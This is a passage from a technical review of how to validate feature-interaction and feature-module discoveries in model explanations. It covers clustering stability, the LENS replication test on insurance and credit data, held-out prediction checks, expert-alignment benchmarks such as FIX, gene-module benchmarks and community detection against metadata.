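A stricter baseline would reveal this. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes null data made by scrambling each column of a dataset separately, which keeps each column's distribution but destroys any connection between columns. If an analyst scrambled the attribution columns this way, the module of eleven would still appear. Moradi offers an optional filter that compares each link with its strength in scrambled data, which should remove the false links.

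Experiments also show that a method can be stable without being correct. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, used synthetic data with known relevant features, so they could score both stability and correctness over 100 bootstrap samples. They measured stability with Nogueira and colleagues' index and regarded values above 0.75 as excellent. In a dataset with 53 features and little data per feature, adding features one at a time to a logistic regression had a stability of 0.88, the highest of the four methods, yet no method consistently found the right features. In a second dataset, with 14 features, the same method had the lowest stability, at 0.67. An exhaustive search for the best subset was the most stable there, at 0.94, and the most often correct. These experiments concern single features, but nothing about modules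 would make repeated errors less likely.

### What clustering theory adds

Some algorithms choose the clustering that scores best on an objective. Ben-David and colleagues proved that, with enough data, such an algorithm is stable whenever only one clustering has the best score, even if that clustering has the wrong number of clusters.

Ben-David and colleagues give an example with K-means, which places *K* centres so that the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre is as small as possible. Suppose the data form two clear clusters, with half of the points spread evenly between 0 and 4 and the other half between 12 and 16. If *K* is 3, the algorithm has to split one of the clusters, and both splits are equally good, so the result changes from sample to sample. People expect a wrong *K* to produce this kind of instability. But if the second cluster holds slightly more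 than half of the points, splitting it is always better once the sample is large enough. The result is then stable, although three is still the wrong number. Few real datasets are perfectly symmetric, so they concluded that stability is a poor tool for choosing the number of clusters.

A similar argument applies to feature modules. A fixed set of features has a finite number of partitions. As the number of explained rows grows, the similarities between features settle at fixed values. Unless two partitions tie for the highest modularity, an algorithm that finds the best one will eventually return it every time, whether or not its modules reflect real interactions.

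Von Luxburg, a co-author of the 2006 paper, later gave a more favourable view. The theorem assumes that the algorithm always finds the best clustering, but in practice K-means starts from random centres and can stop at a worse one. For two well-separated clusters and *K* = 3, if the starting centres are chosen suitably, it splits one cluster in about half of the runs and the other in the rest. Instability from random starts can therefore be a sign that *K* is too large, even when the theorem predicts stability.

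Repeating the discovery is less useful when *K*, the number of clusters, is too small. In one of von Luxburg's examples with three clusters and *K* = 2, the algorithm nearly always merges the same two clusters if all three have equal weight. If one cluster is heavier, it sometimes merges a different two. Two separate feature modules may likewise merge in the same way in every rerun. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) therefore adds a second requirement, that no cluster should itself have a stable partition. A module of 43 features would pass only if attempts to divide it gave different results each time.

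Von Luxburg is cautiously optimistic about stability for K-means, but only for data with a small number of compact clusters, around ten rather than a hundred. Whether this extends to very different algorithms, such as Leiden, is an open question. The size of the change between runs also matters, because any algorithm looks stable if the change is too small, and too large a change destroys the structure. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) also showed that, without strong assumptions about the data, no guarantee can limit the gap between stability measured on a finite sample and true stability.

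### Choosing settings for their stability

Moradi's protocol favours the settings that produce the most stable modules, then evaluates those modules partly by their stability. It does not require different data for the two steps, so a high final index may show only that the search for stable modules succeeded.

To illustrate the size of this bias, suppose an analyst tries 20 equally stable settings, each with a true index of 0.60. If the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of the 20, which the analyst would report, averages 0.69. Drawing more bootstrap resamples reduces only part of the random error, because every resample comes from the same original dataset.

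Choosing the most stable setting without a correction also favours a few large groups because, as von Luxburg points out, instability rises with the number of clusters even in data without any clusters. Moradi partly guards against this by requiring a minimum modularity, or a comparable standard of fit. A single module containing every feature has a modularity of zero, so it would fail any positive minimum. But the minimum does not correct the inflated index of the settings that pass.

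An analyst can choose the settings on one part of the rows, freeze them, and then repeat the discovery on two other parts, training a new model and computing new attributions and modules on each. The analyst then reports the overlap between the two sets of modules. Running the whole procedure on null data, including the search for settings, gives the baseline for this overlap. Splitting the data leaves fewer rows to train each model, so weak modules are harder to find.

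Moradi also reports that more stable modules have more consistent ablation drops and fairness results. This is useful to know before acting on a module, but it compares one kind of repeatability with another. A false module found in every run will also have nearly the same ablation drop each time.

### Replication with two models

The test in LENS, the pair-selection method by Gao and Sun, requires splitting the data into three parts. LENS trains two models with the same algorithm, one on the first part and one on the second. The third part is used only to supply the other features' values when the second model is tested.

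For each pair of features, LENS makes a table of averaged predictions from each model and removes the main effects, as the H-statistic does. Then it compares what remains cell by cell:

*θ* = Σ *r*₁*r*₂ / Σ *r*₁²,

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are matching cells from the first and second model, and the sums give more weight to common categories. The replication ratio *θ* is 1 if the second model reproduces the pattern exactly and 0 if it has nothing of it. The ratio can also be negative, or above 1 if the second model has a stronger version of the same pattern.

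The following example has three vehicle ages and two equally common regions. It lists the remaining values for one region, and the other region has the same values with opposite signs.

| Vehicle age | First model | Second model, case A | Second model, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | +4 | +3 | +2 |
| Medium | −4 | −3 | +2 |
| Old | 0 | 0 | −4 |

In case A, *θ* is (12 + 12 + 0)/(16 + 16 + 0) = 0.75. In case B, it is (8 − 8 + 0)/32 = 0. The second model has a strong interaction in case B too, but with a different pattern. A stability index based only on which pairs each model reports would count case B as a success.

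Each table is the algorithm's typical pattern plus random error from its training sample. A measure of strength multiplies a single table by itself, so the squared errors add up and even a pair without an interaction gets a positive score. Comparing two models trained on separate rows removes this noise because their errors are independent, so the products of those errors average to zero.

LENS multiplies *θ* by the strength of the first model's pattern, which is the root mean square of its cells. This reproduced strength has to be significantly above three limits:

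- a quarter of the pair's own strength in the first model;
- a quarter of the typical strength across all pairs;
- 2% of the standard deviation of the first model's predictions.

A correction for multiple testing covers all the pairs at once and remains valid however the tests depend on one another.

### Two pairs from French motor insurance

Gao and Sun applied LENS to 678,013 French motor policies with nine features, which make 36 pairs. The model predicts the logarithm of the claim rate. The table shows two pairs from the first of five random splits of the data.

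| | Vehicle age and brand | Vehicle age and region |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by strength in the first model | 1 | 5 |
| Strength in the first model | 0.151 | 0.060 |
| Share reproduced by the second model | 78% | 3% |
| Reproduced strength | 0.118 | 0.0019 |
| Limit to exceed | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| Result | Kept | Rejected |

For both pairs, the limit is a quarter of the pair's own strength, because the other two limits, 0.010 and 0.012, are lower. Neither decision is close. The standard error of the first pair's reproduced strength is only 0.0002.

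Most of the first pattern comes from new cars of one brand, B12. The first model predicts a claim rate for them 2.3 times what the separate effects of age and brand would give, a correction of +0.85 on the logarithmic scale. The second model's correction is nearly the same, at +0.70. In the second pair, both models also make large corrections for new cars, but in different regions. Each model had only a few hundred to a few thousand new cars per region to learn from. A ranking by strength would have placed the second pair among the top five.

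Age and brand passed in all five splits, with the second model reproducing between 78% and 106% of the pattern. For age and region, it never reproduced more than 21%. Some weaker patterns also replicated well. Vehicle brand and fuel type ranked only 20th on average, but the pair passed every time, and the second model reproduced an average of 99% of the pattern.

A single split is less reliable for other pairs. For vehicle brand and bonus-malus level (a score based on the driver's claims history), the share reproduced ranged from 8% to 100%, and the pair passed in four of the five splits. Across all five, 15 pairs passed at least once and 11 passed at least four times. The splits reshuffle the same policies, so they are not five independent studies.

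Dividing the data reduces power somewhat. LENS kept an average of 6.6 pairs when each model trained on 20,000 policies, 9 with 50,000 and 12 with about 184,000. At the largest size, it also kept 73% of the pairs it had kept at the smallest, so the additional data mostly added pairs instead of replacing them.

### Which parts of LENS matter

Gao and Sun also removed parts of LENS one at a time. The table gives results with XGBoost. The first two columns come from the sparse and null designs with 50 independent features, and the last two give the average number of pairs kept on the insurance data and on HELOC, a dataset of credit applications.

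| Rule | Sparse: false discovery proportion | Null: runs with any pair | Insurance: pairs kept | HELOC: pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 0.01 | 10% | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| No significance test | 0.03 | 10% | 12.2 | 2.6 |
| No 2% minimum | 0.54 | 100% | 13.0 | 23.2 |
| Strong in both models, patterns not compared | 0.49 | 100% | 21.6 | 16.8 |
| Strong in the first model only | 0.51 | 100% | 23.4 | 30.2 |

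Checking only the strength of interactions in a second model hardly helps. Models that fit noise have some interaction in many pairs, so a false pair can easily be strong enough in both. Comparing the patterns of interaction in the two models removes such pairs.

The significance test makes little difference here because the evaluation sets are large and most pairs are far from their limits. It would matter more with a few hundred evaluation rows. The list depends mostly on where an analyst sets the limits.

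The 2% minimum guards against errors that both models share. Without it, the neural-network version returned an average of 16 of 45 pairs, 146 of 435 and 403 of 1,225 on data with independent features and no interactions. The networks' tables are smooth, so two networks closely reproduce each other's small errors. The ratio can therefore be near 1 even when the effect is too small to matter.

A small decision tree shows how a shared error arises. Suppose the true function is 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, with both features coded +1 or −1. A tree with three final groups can split the rows by *x*₁ and then split just one side by *x*₂.

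| | True value | Tree's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ = −1, *x*₂ = −1 | −4 | −3 |
| *x*₁ = −1, *x*₂ = +1 | −2 | −3 |
| *x*₁ = +1, *x*₂ = −1 | 2 | 2 |
| *x*₁ = +1, *x*₂ = +1 | 4 | 4 |

The four-corner sum is zero for the true values and 4 − 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 for the tree. If the second model's tree splits the same side, it reproduces this false interaction exactly. The error also passes a 2% minimum, so the minimum protects only against small shared errors. Boosting adds many trees and usually leaves much smaller errors.

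The two relative limits cannot replace the minimum, because they compare each pair only with itself and with the other pairs. On F1 to F10, where true interactions set the typical strength, the neural-network version without the minimum had a false discovery proportion of only 0.02. When there are no true interactions, the typical strength reflects only error, so the limits shrink with it. On the insurance data, which contain stronger interactions, removing the minimum added only one pair.

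### Lists that change on credit data

Among the real datasets, the minimum had its largest effect on two credit datasets, each with 23 features and 253 pairs. LENS kept an average of 2 pairs on HELOC and 5.2 on a dataset of credit-card holders from the UCI repository. These short lists were unstable across the five splits, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.05 on HELOC and 0.21 on the card data. Random lists of the same lengths would have similarities of only about 0.005 and 0.01, so the overlap is low but well above chance.

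Gao and Sun consider this normal when no interaction is strong. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a dataset has 20 real interactions, each slightly too weak to pass reliably, with a 10% chance of passing in any split. The average list then contains two pairs, and two lists have an expected similarity of 0.01/0.19, or about 0.05. These numbers match the HELOC figures, even though every pair in the hypothetical lists is real.

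The low overlap shows that a list from a single split is a poor guide to which pairs matter. It cannot show whether the pairs are real, because twenty shared errors with the same chance of passing the minimum would give the same result. Many pairs seem to lie close to the minimum, since lowering it from 2% to 1% lengthened the average HELOC list from 2 pairs to 10.4, and raising it to 3% shortened it to 0.2.

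One clear exception in the card data is the pair of latest repayment status and latest bill amount, the only pair that LENS kept in all five splits. Repayment status also appeared in 16 of the 26 selections across the splits, usually with a different partner. Its involvement in interactions was therefore more repeatable than most of the individual pairs, but a Jaccard similarity between lists of pairs does not capture this.

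## Held-out prediction and outside knowledge

An algorithm can find the same interaction in two samples even if that interaction is of little use for prediction. To measure how useful the discovered interactions are, a tester adds them to an additive model and checks whether this lowers the model's error on rows not used to find them.

### Adding pairs to an additive model

Gao and Sun ran this test on their insurance and credit data. Before running LENS, their two-model selection method, they set aside a fifth of the rows. They then fitted an additive model to the first LENS model's training rows, using one-split trees. Each tree uses only one feature, so their sum contains no interactions. For each selected pair, they added a term equal to the first LENS model's interaction table for that pair times a coefficient. They fitted the coefficients on the second model's training rows and measured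 the loss on the held-out rows.

The loss is the Poisson deviance for insurance claims and the log loss for credit. The additive model alone has an average loss over five splits of 0.3128 on insurance, 0.5508 on HELOC and 0.4312 on the card data. The table shows how much each list of pairs changes these figures, so negative numbers are improvements. The "strongest pairs" are those the first model ranks highest, not checked against a second model.

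| Interactions added | Insurance: pairs | Insurance: change in loss | HELOC: pairs | HELOC: change in loss | Credit cards: pairs | Credit cards: change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 12.0 | −0.0033 | 2.0 | 0.0000 | 5.2 | −0.0009 |
| LENS without its 2% minimum | 13.0 | −0.0033 | 23.2 | +0.0033 | 35.2 | +0.0006 |
| Strongest pairs | 7 | −0.0020 | 10 | +0.0010 | 10 | −0.0009 |
| All pairs | 36 | −0.0037 | 253 | +0.0407 | 253 | +0.0109 |
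| Full XGBoost model instead | – | −0.0073 | – | +0.0125 | – | +0.0013 |

On the insurance data, LENS kept a third of the 36 pairs and achieved 90% of the gain from using all of them, with a range of 85% to 96% across the splits. But using all 36 pairs closed only about half of the gap between the additive model and the full one. The rest of the gap may come from interactions among three or more features, or from the test rescaling the tables without refitting their shapes.

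The seven strongest pairs did worse than the LENS list, but the LENS list is longer, so smaller samples give a fairer comparison. With 20,000 policies per model, the two lists are nearly the same length but share only two pairs on average. Adding the LENS pairs lowered the additive model's deviance from 0.3159 to 0.3132. Adding all 36 pairs lowered it only to 0.3143, and the full XGBoost model, at 0.3173, did worse than the additive model. When Gao and Sun cut the strength ranking to the length of the LENS list, LENS had the lower loss in every split and at every sample size, so the pairs that replicated were also the ones that helped prediction.

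On the two credit datasets, by contrast, the full model was no better than the additive one, so there was little for interactions to add. The LENS pairs did not change the loss on HELOC. On the card data they lowered it by 0.0009, with an improvement in four of the five splits, but the ten strongest pairs did equally well, so prediction gives no reason to prefer the replication test there. Adding all 253 pairs raised the loss on both datasets. HELOC has only about 2,800 rows to train each model, so most of the 253 tables probably contain noise.

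A pair can be a real interaction even if modeling it leaves the loss unchanged. The weak pairs in the test function F7 are real interactions, but each has a standard deviation of about 0.003. A perfect model of one of them would lower the mean squared error by about 0.00001, which is too little to detect with an ordinary test set.

### How a false pair can lower the loss

FAST, which relies on validation error, has the opposite problem, because most of its false pairs helped fit curvature that the additive model had missed.

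For example, suppose the target is 0.5*x*₇² plus noise with variance 0.0625, and the additive model has learned only 0.4*x*₇². If *x*₇ is normally distributed with variance 1, the missing 0.1*x*₇² adds 0.02 to the mean squared error. A term for the pair *x*₇ and *x*₂₀ can be any function of the two features, including one that ignores *x*₂₀. It can therefore supply the missing 0.1*x*₇² and lower the error on new data from 0.0825 to 0.0625, even though the two features don't interact.

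Removing the main effects from each pair's table, as Gao and Sun do, prevents this when the features are independent but is not enough when they are correlated. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ have a correlation of 0.9, their product accounts for 90% of the variance of *x*₁². Adding the product will then improve an additive model that has missed the *x*₁² curve, even though the two features do not interact.

A false pair that includes a correlated copy can also pass the test. Suppose the target contains *x*₀*x*₁, where the two features are independent, and *x*₂ is a copy of *x*₀ with correlation 0.9. The product *x*₂*x*₁ explains 81% of the variance of the true term, so a list with only the false pair would predict much better than an empty list. Including both pairs in the same model would distinguish them, because the false pair adds nothing once the true pair is present.

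The loss also measures the whole list at once, so a few strong pairs can hide many useless ones. Testing pairs one at a time is more informative. Gao and Sun tested vehicle age and region, the pair that looked strong in the first model but did not replicate. The pair's table never significantly lowered the loss on held-out policies.

### Compressing attributions into module scores

Moradi uses prediction differently, to check whether modules preserve the information in the attributions. A model trained on 128 attributions per case had an AUROC (the AUC used earlier, applied to cases instead of pairs) of 0.912. Replacing the attributions with 18 module scores reduced the AUROC to 0.909, the number of parameters from 45,200 to 9,030, and the time per prediction from 2.8 to 1.3 milliseconds.

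This saving is useful, but it is almost no evidence that the 18 modules are the right ones. A module's score is the sum of its features' SHAP attributions, and the attributions of all features add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Dividing the features into different modules doesn't change that total. For example, if four features have attributions of 0.5, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the module scores add up to 0.7 however the features are divided.

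| Grouping | Module scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.7 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 0.8 and −0.1 | 0.7 |
| All four together | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A second model that only adds the module scores ranks the cases exactly as the original model did, however the features are grouped. Even a single module containing all 128 features would preserve that ranking. Moradi's comparison does not include a random grouping into 18 modules, which would probably have done nearly as well.

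A prediction test of modules should penalize a wrong grouping. One option is to train a new model on the original features and allow it to combine features only within a module. If the modules separate features that interact, the loss should rise. The tester would compare this loss with the losses for random modules of the same sizes, because larger modules give the model more freedom.

### Agreement with the actuarial literature

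Existing knowledge of the subject can also provide evidence. Gao and Sun compared the 11 insurance pairs that LENS kept most consistently with the interactions reported in two earlier studies, Schelldorfer and Wüthrich (2019) and Havrylenko and Heger (2024). Each study reported five interactions, two of which appeared in both, and the 11 pairs include all eight distinct interactions.

A random draw of 11 of the 36 pairs would have about a 1 in 180,000 chance of including all eight. The 11 pairs with the highest average strength rank contain six of the eight, so replication also did slightly better than strength alone. But both earlier studies analysed the same public dataset and used fitted models to find their interactions. Their agreement with LENS shows that different methods find similar patterns in these policies, which is weaker evidence than confirmation from another country or another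 insurer's records.

Published results also differ. Havrylenko and Heger's neural network ranked pairs that combine bonus-malus level or vehicle age with regional features highly, and their selection procedure recommended the pair of bonus-malus level and region. LENS kept that pair in only one of the five splits. This would count as a miss in a benchmark based on their neural network, but not in one based on their boosted model.

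For the strongest pair, vehicle age and brand, Gao and Sun could also check the raw claim rates. New cars of brand B12 had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older B12 cars and between 0.10 and 0.19 for new cars of other brands. These rates don't depend on a model, although other differences between the drivers could contribute to them.

### Scoring groups against expert criteria

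*The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) scores how well groups of features in images, text and time series agree with experts. Experts in cosmology, psychology and medicine helped define what makes a group of pixels, words or time points meaningful in six datasets.

The benchmark has explicit groups for two of the datasets. Surgeons outlined the organs in images of gallbladder operations. For chest X-rays, a trained model outlined 14 anatomical structures, because Jin and colleagues could not find a dataset with both diagnoses and outlines. For the other four datasets, the benchmark scores groups with a formula. In maps of matter in the universe, for example, a group scores well if it contains only dense clusters or only empty regions. In a dataset about politeness, a group of words scores well if the words are close in meaning to one category of a politeness dictionary,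 such as gratitude or apology.

The overall score is

FIXScore = (1/*d*) Σ *a*ᵢ,

where *d* is the number of features and *a*ᵢ is the average alignment of all the groups that contain feature *i*. A feature in no group gets zero. When explicit groups exist, a group's alignment is its highest Jaccard similarity with any expert group.

Suppose an image has ten pixels, and the experts marked {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {6, 7} as organs and the rest as background.

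| Groups found | FIXScore |
|---|---|
| The two expert groups | 0.70 |
| One group of all ten pixels | 0.50 |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7}, {8, 9, 10} | 0.46 |

The grouping in the last row never mixes two organs or an organ with the background. Its only mistake is splitting the larger organ, yet it scores lower than putting everything in one group. The perfect grouping scores only 0.70, because the background pixels match no expert group.

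The same thing happened in the real results. The table lists scores for two simple baselines, for Archipelago (the four-corner method that merges overlapping pairs), and for the best method on each dataset.

| Dataset | One group of everything | Random groups | Archipelago | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.465 | 0.108 | 0.327 | 0.364 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.215 | 0.043 | 0.215 | 0.342 |
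| Maps of matter | 0.548 | 0.551 | 0.554 | 0.559 |
| Supernovae | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.257 | 0.262 |
| Politeness | 0.607 | 0.648 | 0.677 | 0.685 |
| Emotion | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.053 | 0.118 |

On the surgery images, putting the whole image in one group scored higher than every method. That score equals the share of the image covered by the largest marked structure, so that structure must fill about 46% of a typical image. On the maps of matter, random groups scored within 0.01 of the best method. The better methods clearly beat both baselines and simple equal-length slices only on the supernova data.

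The politeness score has a different bias. It compares all the words in a group with the same dictionary category, choosing the category that gives the highest average similarity. When each word is its own group, each is compared with the category it matches best. No division of the text into larger, separate groups can score higher than single words, which did come first. The score therefore can't show that a method has found good groups.

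Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods align poorly with expert knowledge, and acknowledge that their criteria do not cover everything experts care about. Their score is meant to measure whether people can interpret the groups of features. Its formula does not involve a model's predictions, so a group can score perfectly even if the model does not use it.

### Gene modules and known regulatory networks

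Biologists have more experience with this kind of benchmark. Their modules are usually groups of correlated genes, and for some organisms, laboratory experiments have shown which proteins, called regulators, switch which genes on or off. Genes with the same regulators should form a module.

Saelens, Cannoodt and Saeys (2018), in *A comprehensive evaluation of module detection methods for gene expression data*, used this knowledge to test 42 methods. They had nine datasets, two each from the bacterium *E. coli* and from yeast, three from humans and two from simulations. They defined the known modules in three ways:

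- genes that share at least one regulator;
- genes with exactly the same set of regulators;
- genes with many connections among them in the regulatory network.

The first definition allows modules to overlap, which rules out the usual scores for partitions, so Saelens and colleagues combined four others. Relevance finds the known module with the highest Jaccard similarity to each reported module and averages these similarities. Recovery does the same for each known module, finding its best match among the reported ones. If the known modules are {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8, 9, 10} and a method reports only the first, its relevance is 1 and its recovery is 0.5. Precision and recall compare which genes appear together.

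They divided each score by its value for randomly permuted known modules to correct for chance. To avoid tuning a method to one dataset, they chose its settings on one dataset and scored it on another.

The best methods all used independent component analysis (ICA), which represents each sample as a mixture of a few underlying patterns. Ordinary clustering came next. Methods that look for genes acting together in only some samples, or that try to reconstruct the regulatory network, did not beat clustering despite their theoretical advantages. The main types of method ranked similarly across the datasets and the three definitions, even though the definitions produced quite different modules. This consistency makes the ranking better evidence than one based on a single set of reference modules.

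Saelens and colleagues replaced ordinary correlation with 15 other similarity measures in four leading clustering methods, and none improved the results. The alternatives found some known gene pairs that correlation had missed, but they missed more pairs that correlation had found. ICA needed many samples, and clustering performed better when there were few.

These rankings may not apply to explanations of predictive models. Grouping features by PCA or ICA came last in Moradi's tests, which assigned each feature to only one component. The ICA methods that did best on gene data instead allow a gene to belong to several modules.

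On the human data, nearly all methods scored at or below random. Saelens and colleagues blamed false connections in the human reference network and switched to a score that measures how well the modules cover each regulator's targets. Their explanation is plausible because the same methods had worked on *E. coli* and yeast. From the human results alone, nobody could have told whether the reference or the methods were at fault.

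### When the knowledge is also an input

Outside knowledge is a fair test only if the method has not already used it. In *Identification of functional gene modules by integrating multi-omics data*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced CLAM, a method that can use known molecular interactions to help find modules. They compared 12 methods on data from colorectal cancer and mouse immune cells, using the same scores as Saelens and colleagues. The versions of CLAM that used known interactions matched the known modules best.

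As a precaution, the known modules were split into five parts, with four used as input to CLAM and the fifth used to score it. But biological databases often draw on the same experiments, so a module in the fifth part may be closely related to interactions in the other four. A gain from using this input therefore shows that it helps recover similar information. The version of CLAM that did not use known interactions had no clear advantage over two older clustering methods.

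A second measure was the number of biological functions that were unusually common in at least one of a method's modules. Combining several types of data raised this count considerably, although it had hardly affected agreement with the known modules. The count tended to rise with the total number of genes in the modules, so it partly measures how many genes a method includes.

### Disease associations in the DREAM challenge

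Choobdar, Ahsen and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of network module identification across complex diseases*, did not use a list of correct modules. They ran an open competition in the DREAM series, in which teams looked for modules in six networks of human genes and proteins. The organizers hid the names of the genes and the networks so that teams could not use existing knowledge of diseases. Modules had to contain 3 to 100 genes and could not overlap.

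The competition scored methods using 180 genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of many people to find variants linked to a disease or trait. A method's score was the number of its modules whose genes were significantly associated with at least one trait. These studies use completely different data from the networks, so an error in a network is unlikely to recur in them. Teams could see their scores on some of the studies during the competition, but the organizers kept the others for the final round.

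The five best of the 42 methods in the main contest scored between 55 and 60, and the rest scored 50 or below. The five used four types of algorithm and found different modules. Several methods agreed on only 46% of the successful modules in a given network, so a module that one method misses may still have support from disease data.

Modularity, which Modules of Influence relies on, had a correlation of 0.45 with the score, so it accounted for only about 20% of the differences between methods.

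Counting successes can reward splitting modules, since dividing one large disease pathway into three can turn one success into three. *Adapting Community Detection Algorithms for Disease Module Identification in Heterogeneous Biological Networks* reports that favouring small, compact modules gave 50% more successes than traditional approaches on the same data. Among the competition entries, however, neither the number nor the size of the modules was correlated with the score, so small modules alone are not enough for a high score.

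The two biological benchmarks also gave different results for WGCNA, a popular method that clusters genes by their correlations. Saelens and colleagues found that it was one of the better clustering methods. Choobdar and colleagues found that it was not competitive, probably because it was not designed for networks like theirs. Neither result is wrong, since the benchmarks used different tasks and different outside knowledge.

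### Labels and the groups behind a network

Network science has the same difficulty. Researchers often test community-detection algorithms on networks whose members have labels, such as the political leaning of a blog, and treat those labels as the correct groups.

Hric, Darst and Fortunato (2014), in *Community detection in networks*, compared the communities found by many algorithms with such labels. Agreement was fairly good on the small networks that researchers had used for years. On large networks, the Normalized Mutual Information rarely exceeded 0.3 and was sometimes below 0.1, even for each algorithm's best result.

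Better optimization would not have solved the problem. In a network of internet providers, grouping the providers by country gives a modularity of 0.38, while one algorithm found groups with a modularity of 0.52, so maximizing modularity would not recover the countries. Hric and colleagues suggest that either the usual idea of a community needs to change or the links alone do not contain enough information to recover the labels.

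Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) argue in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* that labels should not serve as ground truth. Labels describe the members of a network, whereas the true groups, if any exist, are those that influenced which links formed. Nobody observes those groups in a real network.

A well-known example is a karate club with 34 members that split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers usually treat the factions as the correct grouping. One standard statistical model instead divides the club into leaders and followers. A variant that accounts for members' different numbers of ties comes closer to the factions, so it scores higher on the usual test. If the available labels had identified the club's officers instead, the first model might have scored higher on the same network.

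Even the faction labels are misleading for one member, who had more ties to the president's side but joined the instructor's. He did so because he was two weeks from his black-belt exam and would have had to start again as a novice on the president's side. An algorithm that groups him with his friends is marked wrong, even though that grouping correctly reflects his friendships.

Peel and colleagues also prove two general results. The first is that a network does not determine the groups that produced it, because processes with different groups can generate the same links. The linear design in Modules of Influence has a similar ambiguity.

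The second is a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that every algorithm has the same average accuracy over all possible community-detection problems, weighted equally. An algorithm that is better than another on some problems must therefore be worse on others. Accuracy here is measured with a version of mutual information that corrects for chance.

The theorem's average includes every possible pairing of networks and correct groups, most of which no scientist would encounter. Peel and colleagues point out that one method can still be best for a particular kind of problem, such as gene regulation. But the theorem does rule out a benchmark that would identify the best method for all purposes.

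### What a mismatch can mean

Peel and colleagues list four possible explanations for disagreement between modules and labels, including the usual one, that the algorithm is at fault. Each has a counterpart for feature modules.

| Explanation | Example with feature modules |
|---|---|
| The labels are irrelevant | Experts group survey questions by the page they were printed on |
| The labels and the modules describe different structure | Experts group features by subject, but features from different subjects interact |
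| There are no groups to find | The model is additive |
| The algorithm failed | The method misses a strong interaction |

When the method explains a predictive model, a fifth possibility is that the experts are right about the world and the method is right about the model. For example, if a network recognizes birds by their background, the mismatch between the explanation and the experts' knowledge reveals a fault in the network.

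Labels can still be useful. Peel and colleagues test whether labels are related to a network by grouping its members by label and calculating how many bits it takes to record the links, given how common links are within and between the groups. They then shuffle the labels many times and repeat the calculation. Unrelated labels would describe the links no better than shuffled ones, so labels that need unusually few bits are related to the network, even if an algorithm would never find them as communities.

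In three networks of lawyers at one firm, several different labels passed this test, so none of them could be the only correct answer. Labeling malaria genes by the parasite they came from gave a p-value above 0.05 in eight of nine networks.

The same idea works for the insurance pairs. An expert might group the nine features by subject, with four about the vehicle (power, age, brand and fuel), two about the driver (age and bonus-malus level) and three about the location (region, area type and population density). Six of the 11 stable LENS pairs fall within a group. Only 25 of the 1,260 ways to assign the features to groups of these sizes (2%) put six or more pairs within a group, so the subjects are probably related to the interactions. But the other five pairs, including driver age and region, cross subjects, and a benchmark that treated the subjects as the correct modules would count all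 five as errors.

A second method from Peel and colleagues examines how labels and detected groups differ. It starts with every member in its labelled group and gradually allows members to move to groups that improve the model's fit. If the fit improves steadily, the detected groups refine the labels. If it stays level and then jumps, the labels and the detected groups describe different structures.

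Outside knowledge is most convincing when it emerges after the discovery. One module from the DREAM challenge contained 25 genes and was associated with height. A later genetic study linked variants in seven of these genes to height, far more than chance would explain. This supports the module as a set of genes that matter for height, but does not establish which genes belong together. Known gene functions divide the module into two smaller groups, one that forms collagen fibres and one that forms elastic fibres.

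## Comparing explanation methods with one another

Where no outside knowledge exists, researchers often compare the results of different explanation methods. Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. In the five-feature example, clustering the raw data, clustering the attributions and searching for interactions each gave a different grouping, although all three worked as intended.

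Agreement between methods also does not prove that an interaction exists. In a vote among these three methods, {*x*₁, *x*₂} and {*x*₃, *x*₄} would each get two votes, although *x*₃ and *x*₄ do not interact. Methods that explain the same fitted model also share its errors. Any accurate measure of interaction strength would have ranked vehicle age and region highly in the first insurance model, but the second model did not reproduce that interaction.

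Two papers on the same explanation method show how easily a researcher can interpret both agreement and disagreement with another method as support. Oh (2026), in *Beyond feature attribution*, takes a correlation of 0.93 with SHAP on medical insurance data as support for the method, but takes low correlations on other regression tasks as evidence that SHAP distorts the model. Neither result could therefore have counted against the method. The paper also reports that smoking has almost no effect of its own on predicted charges. Oh's paper on individual predictions calls this result an artefact of a rule that credited a feature only if it alone matched the accuracy of the full model. Under the corrected definition, smoking's own effect averaged $7,776, close to its total effect of $8,207. The correlation with SHAP had not exposed the error because it compared only each feature's total importance.

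The corrected paper states that agreeing with SHAP or LIME is not evidence that a method is correct, nor is disagreeing with them evidence that it is better. On wine data, for example, the feature rankings from Oh's method and LIME had a rank correlation of only 0.30, but removing the top-ranked features lowered the predicted probability by almost the same amount, 0.146 for Oh's method and 0.148 for LIME. A random ranking lowered it by 0.097.

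### Modularity on different networks

Modularity is not a common measure for methods that cluster a network, because each method computes it on its own network. Suppose six features form two interacting groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, while the correlated pairs are {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {3, 6}. If all links within a network have the same weight, the network of correlations has three separate links, and the network of interactions has two triangles.

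| Modules | Modularity on the correlation network | Modularity on the interaction network |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 4}, {2, 5}, {3, 6} | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} | −0.50 | 0.50 |

When each method is scored on its own network, the correlation method gets 0.67 and the interaction method 0.50. Someone looking for interactions would therefore choose the wrong modules going by these scores. Scoring both results on one network does not help, because modules score better on the network they came from. The number of groups also affects the score. A network that falls into *c* equal, unconnected groups has a modularity of 1 − 1/*c*, so three groups score higher than two even when both divisions are perfect for their networks.

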